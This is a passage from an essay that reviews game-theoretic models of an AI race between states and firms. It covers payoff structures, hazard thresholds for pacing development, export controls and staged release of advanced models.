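Even opponents of racing disagree about how likely a rival would be to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race could cause a war, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. An attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Such disbelief weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument for now, but it also weakens the case for racing, since a government that does not believe in superintelligence has little reason to race towards it.

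Fear of war does not necessarily produce restraint either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models competition between the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which each sabotages the other. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition more intense and less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misalignment, misuse and the spread of the technology.

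Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would give a developer a decisive advantage, which is why they lowered T from 4 to 3 in their payoff table. They argue that a developer might be able to dominate rivals many generations behind but not a rival one step behind. Large leads are also hard to keep, because competitors can steal a model's weights, train their own systems on its outputs, or sabotage the data centres it runs in. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might create a large enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control.

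The two arguments are hard to combine, because the smaller the advantage from winning, the less reason a rival has to start a war over it. But an advocate of racing has to answer both, because if the advantage is large enough to justify the race, it is also large enough for a rival to start a war over.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered P, the payoff when both race, because they think a race creates several dangers that technical progress alone cannot remove. Aligning AI with its users' intentions would not stop those users from misusing it, nor would it prevent a war or a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow their instructions. The remedies include laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which all take time.

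They also answer the claim that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next one replaces it. Many safety tests are also useful only if the developer can stop when the results are bad, and a developer in a race may be unable to stop.

These two cuts left racing weakly dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last step was to raise R, the payoff when neither state races, from 3 to 5. States that hold back together could share safety research, agree on tests and become less likely to fight each other. This produced a stag hunt, with payoffs of 5 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone (T), 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The result therefore depends on states cooperating in these ways as well as not racing. But a lone racer also has less time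 for safety work and may provoke a war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counted those dangers only against the mutual race. Counting them against T as well would have lowered it below 3 and made joint restraint stable even with R at 3.

### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that even verification that is far from perfect could make an agreement work.

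Another example in the same paper implies a much higher figure. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. Building therefore carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 percent for holding back, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

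The example leaves out the dangers of war and of a seizure of power at home. If these dangers raised the total risk of building to 25 percent, restraint would be the better choice, and 75 percent confidence in China would be enough to justify it. Katzke and Futerman estimate neither danger, so under their argument the level of trust required could be anywhere from very low to very high.

They also say that any non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer joint restraint. This follows from their assumption that states want only to survive. Such a state gains nothing by dominating a rival that poses no threat, so W in the post's formula is 0, and so is the threshold. A government that also wants wealth, prestige or power over others has a positive W, so whether it prefers restraint depends on the size of the risk.

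### Four outcomes of one model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* combines several of these considerations in one model. Two states choose between racing and pausing, and one, the frontrunner, may be more capable than the other, the laggard. Pausing here means developing superintelligence with maximum safety, so a joint pause still ends with a winner. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *w* if its rival wins safely, where *w* is the winner's advantage. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be greater than 1.

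A state that pauses and wins causes no catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing one. That figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent, but many of them think other disasters, such as a permanent loss of control, are more likely than extinction.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If σ is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Greater uncertainty makes extra speed less likely to decide the race.

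Let *f* be the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, *s* the safety level of a racer (0.85), and B = (1 − *s*)/σ. Two conditions then determine the outcome. The laggard is willing to join a pause if

C > [*w*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × *f* − 1.

The frontrunner pauses even against a racing laggard if

C > [*sw*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − *f*) − 1.

The four possible combinations correspond to four outcomes.

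- Preemption: neither condition holds, and both states race.
- Trust: only the laggard's condition holds. Joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- Subversion: only the frontrunner's condition holds. It pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.
- Safe Harmony: both conditions hold, and both states pause.

When the winner takes everything (*w* = 1) and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are as follows.

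| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Laggard joins a pause | Frontrunner pauses against a racer | Outcome between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 | Trust |
| 90% | C above 3.7 | C above 1.0 | Subversion |

Racing is therefore dominant between equals only while the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. (This ratio is not comparable with the 9 and 99 above, because losing is worth 0 in this model, whereas a joint pause is worth 0 in the post.) A smaller prize or a less certain technology makes pausing easier. If *w* is 0.7, the thresholds for equals fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

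Safe Harmony is possible because the danger comes from the winner's carelessness, so a state that pauses might still win and prevent a catastrophe. In the LessWrong post, a cautious player can't do this because it loses to a rival that builds.

The table also shows that trust solves the problem only when the states are fairly evenly matched. With these numbers, the Trust outcome disappears once the frontrunner's chance of winning exceeds about 79 percent. A laggard that far behind has little to lose by gambling, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will join a pause. At C = 2, a frontrunner with a 90 percent chance would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would take advantage by racing.

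The argument depends on C, which is how much worse a disaster would be than losing to a rival, in the judgement of the people who decide. The paper does not estimate C, but argues that governments and the public increasingly see the harm as high. It cites open letters, summits, the new AI safety institutes and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. That poll measures whether people think a disaster is possible, not how decision-makers would compare one with losing to a rival. *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), a later essay from the Chair Ethics and AI research group at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm.

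### Players who disagree about the danger

In all of these models, both players have the same estimate of the risk. Suppose instead that doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, and that one government puts the probability of doom at 20 percent while the other puts it at 5 percent. The worried government then has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and the confident one has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both will race if the worried government knows its rival's view. Promises and inspections can't help, because the confident government intends to race. An agreement would need penalties, or evidence that raised the confident government's estimate above 10 percent.

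Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could build trust largely by showing each other that they are rational. That is not enough, because rational governments can disagree about the danger, as experts who have studied the same evidence do. A government also has to judge how dangerous its rival thinks the race is. Two governments that both put the risk at 20 percent could still race if each suspected the other was less worried.

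Even two governments that know they are in a stag hunt may keep racing, because neither wants to stop first. They still need some way to move to restraint together.

A false belief that a rival is racing can also start a race that nobody wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was not yet a real race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and developers were giving many frontier models away. They feared that an American decision to race would convince China that it had to race as well. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. By contrast, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, pointed to an announcement by Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese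 company Alibaba, of a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. That is evidence about one company's plans, but it does not show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They consider this case unrealistic because a rival's choice depends partly on what it sees others doing. Bessent assumes the opposite when he says China won't pause, and no government has yet tested his claim by offering China a joint pause.

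## The case that high risk makes profit-seeking firms slow down

Companies can watch their rivals and adjust their speed in response, but most of the models described so far leave this out. Fudenberg and Koh built two models in 2026 that include it. In both, a disaster costs each firm its future profits and nothing else. The firms have no regulator and no concern for outsiders, yet they slow down if the danger is high enough. The results below assume that each firm immediately sees what its rival does, and restraint is harder when there are delays.

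### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* models two identical firms that advance their technology at the same fixed speed and choose only when to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is and comes from advancing it further, as if crossing a hidden threshold would set off a disaster. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

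A firm deciding whether to keep developing a little longer compares the percentage by which further development would raise all its future profits with the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If another month of development would permanently raise profits by 3 percent and carry a 1 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues. If the chance of disaster were 5 percent, the firm would prefer to stop, provided its rival stopped too.

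Fudenberg and Koh find a limit on how far such firms can go by imagining a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop for good. This firm keeps expecting to pull ahead, so it overestimates the profits from continuing. It still stops once the hazard rate reaches the profit growth it expects, and firms without this false belief never go past that point.

The proof works backwards from the last firm still developing. Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling and one stops. The other now has a rival that has stopped for good, so its best choice is to stop too. Either firm can therefore end the danger by stopping first. If it continues, it can earn at most what it would earn if its rival had stopped, and at the ceiling that is less than it gets from stopping. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops can count on the rest to follow.

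Development also has a floor, the point where a monopolist (a firm whose rival never started) would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The two firms will not stop together below the floor either, because each would gain by waiting a moment, letting the other stop and then pulling ahead.

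### Firms stop, but late

In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market. A firm's own progress enlarges its prize at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time. Progress also wins market share from a rival that stands still, which adds another 0.5 when the firms are level. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows over time *t* as 0.2e^(0.4*t*). The ceiling is where the hazard catches up with the gain that the mistaken firm expects:

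0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2e^(0.4*t*), so *t* = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.5.

A monopolist gains less from going on, because it already has most of the market. Its gain from extra market share shrinks to 1/(e^*t* + 1), so the floor is where

0.3 + 1/(e^*t* + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4*t*), which gives *t* ≈ 1.9.

If one firm stopped at 1.9, its rival would continue to about 2.75 and take some 70 percent of the market. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm has the role of stopping first. With these numbers, that firm avoids this loss by continuing to the ceiling, where both firms stop together.

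By then the chance that a disaster has already happened is 78 percent. If the firms split the market equally whatever they did, the floor and the ceiling would both be at about 1.0, and the chance of disaster would be 22 percent. Two rivals that could commit to a common stopping date would also stop at that point. Competition for market share accounts for the difference. Each firm acts as if progress raised its profits at a rate of 0.8, but because both are advancing, its profits actually grow at 0.3.

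A more dangerous technology brings the ceiling down. The other numbers in the table stay the same.

| Hazard at the start | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

Firms that stop at the ceiling are safer with the more dangerous technology because they stop sooner. If the hazard stayed at 0.2 instead of growing, there would be no ceiling, because the expected gain from continuing would always exceed the danger.

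Tan's finding that a worse disaster does not deter a developer seems to contradict this, but Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, and Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result under that assumption. Another of their examples has a constant hazard of 1. If the unit of time is a year, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times that profit, and stopping alone while the rival races forever is worth 0.74 times. These payoffs have the pattern of a stag hunt. Stopping alone would not be the better choice at any hazard, however high, but a firm does better by stopping if it can count on its rival to follow.

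The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If firms' existing systems could cause a disaster at any time, stopping would leave that danger in place. A firm would then stop only when its percentage gain from further progress fell to

(growth of the hazard)/(discount rate + hazard),

where the discount rate measures how much less a firm values later profits than earlier ones. A high hazard makes this fraction smaller, so it now encourages firms to go on. Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having nothing left to lose, because they already expect a disaster to cut their profits short. In the market-share example, with a discount rate of 0.1, the fraction never exceeds 0.4. The gain for level firms is 0.8, so the ceiling disappears.

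### When firms can slow down and resume

A company that stops development can usually start again, but the argument for the ceiling depends on stopping being permanent. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, when critics were warning that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits. They wanted to know when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

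Two firms each choose how fast to advance their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and can change speed at any moment. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a constant speed *g* below 1. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a threshold that rises with safety. The hazard can grow as capability moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. The firms can avoid this risk by pacing themselves, which means that both move along the threshold at speed *g*.

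If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, the firm's profits are proportional to e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

The hazard changes as a race pulls away from safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard, written *h* here. It is the constant hazard that would make racing for ever exactly as profitable as it is with the changing one. With a discount rate of *r*, two level firms on the safety threshold each expect the following, per unit of current profit:

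- if both pace for ever: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- if both race for ever: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + *h*)

Racing together makes profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) but also brings a loss of *h*. The firms therefore prefer to pace together once *h* exceeds that gain.

If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, the rival's progress hurts it either way, so by slowing down it gives up the full benefit of its own extra speed, (1 − *g*)α. It has a reason to slow down alone only if *h* is higher than (1 − *g*)α. The two cutoffs divide the possible cases into three regions.

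| Effective hazard | Racing strategy | Pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Permanent pacing cannot last |
| Between the cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The width of the middle region is (1 − *g*)β, which is how much one firm gains when its rival slows down. If a rival's progress did no harm, β would be 0 and the region would vanish, because neither firm would need the other to slow down.

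The theorem behind the table concerns two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best moment to wait for the firm behind. Level firms race until they reach the safety threshold and then move along it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the racing strategy fails above the upper cutoff, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while. They do not rule out every other kind of race.

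Firms can also cooperate in unsafe ways. When α is larger than *r* plus the hazard, the middle region has an equilibrium that gives both firms a higher payoff than pacing does. In this equilibrium, the firms take turns pushing beyond the safety threshold, and each accepts the risk from the other's turn in exchange for taking its own.

### The same hazard can lead to safety or disaster

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0. At an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm expects 1/2.5 = 0.40 if both pace and 1/2.9 = 0.345 if both race. Both outcomes are equilibria. Disaster never happens if the firms pace, but it is eventually certain if they race. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, as in Fudenberg and Koh's version of this example, racing firms reach a 50 percent chance of disaster after about 0.66 units of time.

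Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In the same example, one firm starts on the safety threshold with a small lead. It slows to the pace of safety, and its rival, which is still racing, catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then starts pacing too, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader. If the rival keeps racing, the leader loses its lead and has to race again, for a total of 0.340, which is less than the 0.345 it would have had by racing from the start.

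The loss is small, though, and the possible gain is about five times as large. A leader with these payoffs should try slowing down if it thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that its rival will slow down too. This threshold is much lower than in many of the earlier examples because the leader can see what its rival does after catching up and immediately resume racing if necessary.

The ability to respond also changes which game the firms are playing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and each firm had to commit at the start to pacing or racing forever. The first firm's payoffs would be as follows.

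| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Firm races** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a firm that breaks away gets the payoff of 0.417 only if its rival never reacts. If the rival sees the breakaway and races too, the firm gets 0.345, less than the 0.400 it had. So with the same profits and the same danger, racing is dominant when firms cannot respond to each other, but it is only one of two equilibria when they can.

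### Why low risk is worse

Below the lower cutoff, the firms gain nothing by cooperating. With an effective hazard of 0.4 in the example, racing together is worth 0.417 and pacing together 0.400, so the game is deadlock. A firm that races from a level start on the threshold can guarantee itself at least 0.417, because its rival cannot go any faster and so cannot take the lead or add to the danger, which means that no threat or promise can make the firm accept 0.400.

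A race that continues forever with a low but constant risk of disaster is as certain to end in disaster as one with a high risk, only later. Firms accept this because they discount the distant future and stand to lose only profits, but the public may see it very differently.

Fudenberg and Koh also prove a stronger result, that low risk leads to perpetual racing in every equilibrium, including those in which firms reward or punish each other's past behaviour. The proof requires *r* + *h* to be greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example. With *r* at 3 and *h* at 0.4, the sum is 3.4, so the proof does not rule out temporary slowdowns, though the firms still cannot pace together for ever.

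Firms that start slowing down too late can also end up racing. In the version of the model where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the safety threshold, two equally advanced firms that have crossed the threshold will pause until safety catches up only if they are less than about 0.65 units above it. At that distance, they have about a 7 percent chance of surviving the wait. Beyond it, they prefer to keep racing and collect what profits they can before the disaster.

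### Faster safety work and more patient firms

When safety improves faster, firms that keep pace with it can move faster, so they give up less by not racing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. Racing firms also outpace safety by less, which reduces the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.45. But the cutoffs fall proportionally more than the hazard, which now exceeds the upper cutoff, so the racing strategy is no longer an equilibrium.

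Safety research can thus both make a given system less dangerous and reduce what firms give up by holding back, but it may not be enough to end a race. If the hazard rises slowly with the distance from safety, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop. With the profits and discount rate in the example, this happens whenever each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard. In the version above, each unit adds 6.4.

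Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as fixed, whatever the firms do. If advocates of racing are right that safety researchers need more capable systems to study, pacing would slow safety progress too, and firms would have to slow down even more to stay on the threshold.

Patience matters because a race grows more dangerous as it goes on, and a firm that cares about profits many years ahead gives more weight to that later danger. Halving the discount rate in the example from 3 to 1.5 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.26, above the upper cutoff. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the threshold, patience would make no difference to the cutoffs. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind this year has little reason to be so patient.

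### How high the risk would have to be

Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for how much danger firms interested only in profit would accept, but do not estimate the hazard of developing AI. If racing together made profits grow 30 percentage points a year faster than pacing, the firms would prefer to race until the effective hazard reached 0.3 a year, which is equivalent to a 26 percent chance of disaster within a year.

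The 10 percent chance of doom that Amodei and Musk have each given as a minimum is much lower than this. Spread over ten years, it is a hazard of about 0.01 a year. Firms that believed this figure and cared only about profit would be well within the range where both prefer to race. The argument that danger restrains profit-seeking firms is sound, but at the levels of danger these executives mention, it implies that firms will race unless extra speed adds very little to profits.

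Extinction would also kill the executives and everyone they know. Fudenberg and Koh leave such losses out and note that including them would make pacing easier to sustain. If executives counted a further loss worth nine times the company, and the hazard were constant above the threshold, the hazard at which they preferred joint pacing would fall from 0.3 to 0.03. To lower it to 0.01, that further loss would have to be worth about 29 times the company. Someone who regards extinction as incomparably worse than losing a business would easily put the loss that high, but an investor who thinks only of returns would not.

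The firms must also agree about the danger. They don't need to know where a disaster would strike, but both must know how the hazard rises, and each must know that the other knows. If one firm in the example put the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, both would race, as in the earlier models. The more worried firm would have reason to slow down while in the lead only if its estimate were above 1.0.

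*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows that whether competitors can sustain any caution depends entirely on the one that values winning most. Any number of players make a single, simultaneous choice of how few restrictions to place on a technology. Fewer restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but the least careful player determines the danger to everyone. As in RAND's model, holding back alone makes nobody safer, so maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have identical profits, so their model excludes the case where one firm prevents caution because it values winning more than the others do.

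Adding firms has different effects in the two approaches. Polborn finds that two competitors can be the worst number, because in a larger field a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. By Polborn's formula, this holds only while the most eager player values winning the prize less than avoiding the catastrophe. If that player values the prize more, a third competitor adds to the pressure. Firms with only profits to lose are an extreme case of this. In the market-share example, having ten equal firms instead of two would raise the ceiling from 3.5 to about 4.5, because each firm would have a small business to lose and a large market to win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

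In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, profits rise smoothly with capability, no firm ever wins outright, and a firm that loses its lead can stay in business. These assumptions fit companies competing for customers better than they fit the race for decisive military advantage that Aschenbrenner expects. In the example, a leader that slows down gives up a small head start while it waits for its rival. If that head start were about to become permanent control over everyone else, waiting would mean giving up that control, and a rival that caught up would have much less reason to stop there.

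## Restricting access to advanced capabilities

A leading developer would find it easier to slow down if its rivals could not use the time to catch up. Access control is one way to stop them, and the term covers three different policies. A developer can choose who may use a finished model, for example by releasing it to vetted users first. It can also protect the model's weights from theft and its outputs from imitation. And a government can deny rivals the inputs for building their own models, above all advanced chips.

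Limiting who can use a model mainly reduces misuse. It does little to slow development, because a company that withholds one model can keep training the next. Preventing theft and copying lengthens the leader's head start, and denying chips to rivals slows them directly. But both policies can also make coming second worse, which gives rivals more reason to race.

### Giving defenders a head start

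The case for vetted release is clearest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws but defenders also need time to repair them. Anthropic used this argument in April 2026, when it decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The software developer Willison agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

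Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws, so the value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can repair them.

Google gave defenders a much shorter head start. On 28 October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) calls Google's strongest model, and opened it first to selected security teams. It planned to add others through its Fairwind programme, which had more than 650 partners. Applicants to Fairwind must pass a background check, Google requires logs of their use, and they may not share access, according to Cornelißen's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a report on a German news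 site. Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), which left defenders little time to repair flaws if patching is the bottleneck.

Companies can also restrict what people do with a model instead of who gets it. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has been on general sale since September, while only vetted organisations may use Mythos. Fable declines risky requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals. Restricting use costs a company less than withholding the model, because it can still sell to everyone, but this approach depends on effective safeguards. In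 June Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the pause would last until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The training delay is a form of pacing because it postpones a more capable model, whereas the release pause only limits who can use the models Anthropic already has.

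### Protecting a lead

A lead can give a developer time to be cautious. If a rival needs nine months to match the leader's best model, the leader can stop for almost nine months without being overtaken. If the rival steals the weights, the leader loses that time at once. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, shortens the lead more gradually. Anyone who can query a model can collect its outputs, so a restricted release can also make copying harder.

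Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He thought a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without sacrificing the American lead. To protect that lead, he backed limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better defences against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he also supported three bills, which the blogger thezvi listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

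It is uncertain how much time this gains. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimated that American developers rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months, and lead one another by a few months at most. Thezvi thinks the lead over China is larger. But a single American company has less time than that, because its lead over domestic rivals is smaller and export controls do not widen it. A six-week delay could use up much of a lead of a few months.

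Chip controls also do not reliably keep out new competitors. Successive American administrations have restricted exports of critical technology, and Abraham and colleagues note that China and the European Union have launched similar policies. But in February 2025, with American controls in force, Amodei said that the Chinese company DeepSeek was perhaps joining the few firms able to train leading models. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said that DeepSeek's low costs followed an existing trend and that people were overreacting to them, but that a new competitor was concerning.

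### Denying or sharing the benefits

In RAND's model, the runner-up's payoff, B, is lower if the winner refuses to share AGI and higher if it provides access. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how this affects the race, but the effect follows from their formula, in which the gain from racing against a rival that holds back is (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). The following illustration uses their symbols and the earlier numbers, with A = 100, *x* = 0.3 and a shared cost *c* of 12.

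| Runner-up's payoff B | Gain from racing alone | Shared cost *c* | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all benefit denied) | 20 | 12 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 (original example) | 16 | 12 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 (benefits shared) | 10 | 12 | Stag hunt |

Giving the runner-up no benefit makes racing more attractive to both countries, since either might lose. With sharing, racing is no longer the dominant strategy once B is above 40. But even with B at 50, a country would need to be more than 83 percent confident that its rival would slow down before it did so itself.

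These figures leave the winner's payoff unchanged. If the extra 30 for the runner-up came out of the winner's 100, A would fall to 70, the gain from racing would fall to 4, and the required confidence would be only 33 percent. But both countries must believe in advance that the winner will share, and a winner with a decisive advantage would have little reason to do so. States might therefore offer access as part of an agreement on restraint.

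Denying a rival chips affects its odds of winning as well as the prize. Suppose controls leave the rival with a 10 percent chance of winning if both countries pace, and racing while the leader paces would raise this only to 15 percent. With A and B back at 100 and 20, the rival's gain from racing would be 0.05 × 80 = 4, well below the cost of 12, so it would have no reason to race if the leader held back.

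Controls that set a rival back without limiting its ability to catch up could make it less willing to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a bigger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause alone but the laggard less willing to join the pause.

Chip controls can also look like defection to the country they target, and Anthropic's own statements make that reading more plausible. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing described new cyber capabilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead".

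### How the price of computing affects safety

Making chips more expensive for everyone is a milder policy than denying them to a rival. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how the price of computing power, or compute, changes developers' spending on safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes it less likely to cause a disaster. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

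- *p* = *b* × (compute spent on performance)^β
- *s* = *a* × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ *p*^θ

Here *a* and *b* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly each kind of work responds to more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. In the main version, *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The winner receives a prize of 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, there is no prize and every developer suffers a loss.

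For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise makes each developer halve its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 2, the cut in safety work multiplies *s* by 0.71, but the lower performance doubles it. If *s* starts at 4, it rises to about 5.7, and the developer's chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80 to 85 percent. If θ is only 0.5, the cut in safety work outweighs the effect of lower performance, and the chance falls to 77 percent.

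Expensive compute therefore helps if capability grows faster than safety as developers scale up both, and hurts if safety work gains more from extra compute. Jensen and colleagues cite research showing that performance follows a power law in compute, as it does in their equations. They acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales, so the model does not show whether real chip prices should go up or down.

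They also consider charging developers different prices. A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely, because the developer spends too much of the additional compute on performance. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can hardly compete and the subsidised one can concentrate on safety. This second result depends on the prize being fixed, since a developer that valued greater capability for its own sake might keep improving performance even after its rivals had stopped being a threat.

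In the model, subsidising the more careful developer is the better choice only in some cases. If careful means believing that safety is expensive to achieve, subsidising that developer is better than subsidising its competitor when their beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If careful means expecting a disaster to be worse, it is often better to subsidise the less worried developer. A lead reduces that developer's pressure to cut corners, and the more worried one will not cut many corners to catch up. So believing that Anthropic, or the United States, is somewhat more careful than its rivals is not enough to justify helping it get further ahead.

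Export controls also create a price difference between rivals, though Jensen and colleagues do not model them. By analogy, a control that left the rival in serious contention might push it to cut corners, while one that practically removed it from the race would let the leader spend more on safety. Developers cannot enter or leave the race in the model, so it does not cover cases where high prices keep new developers out. Jensen and colleagues also found their main results as patterns when they solved the game numerically for many sets of values, and did not prove that they hold in general.

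### How long restrictions last

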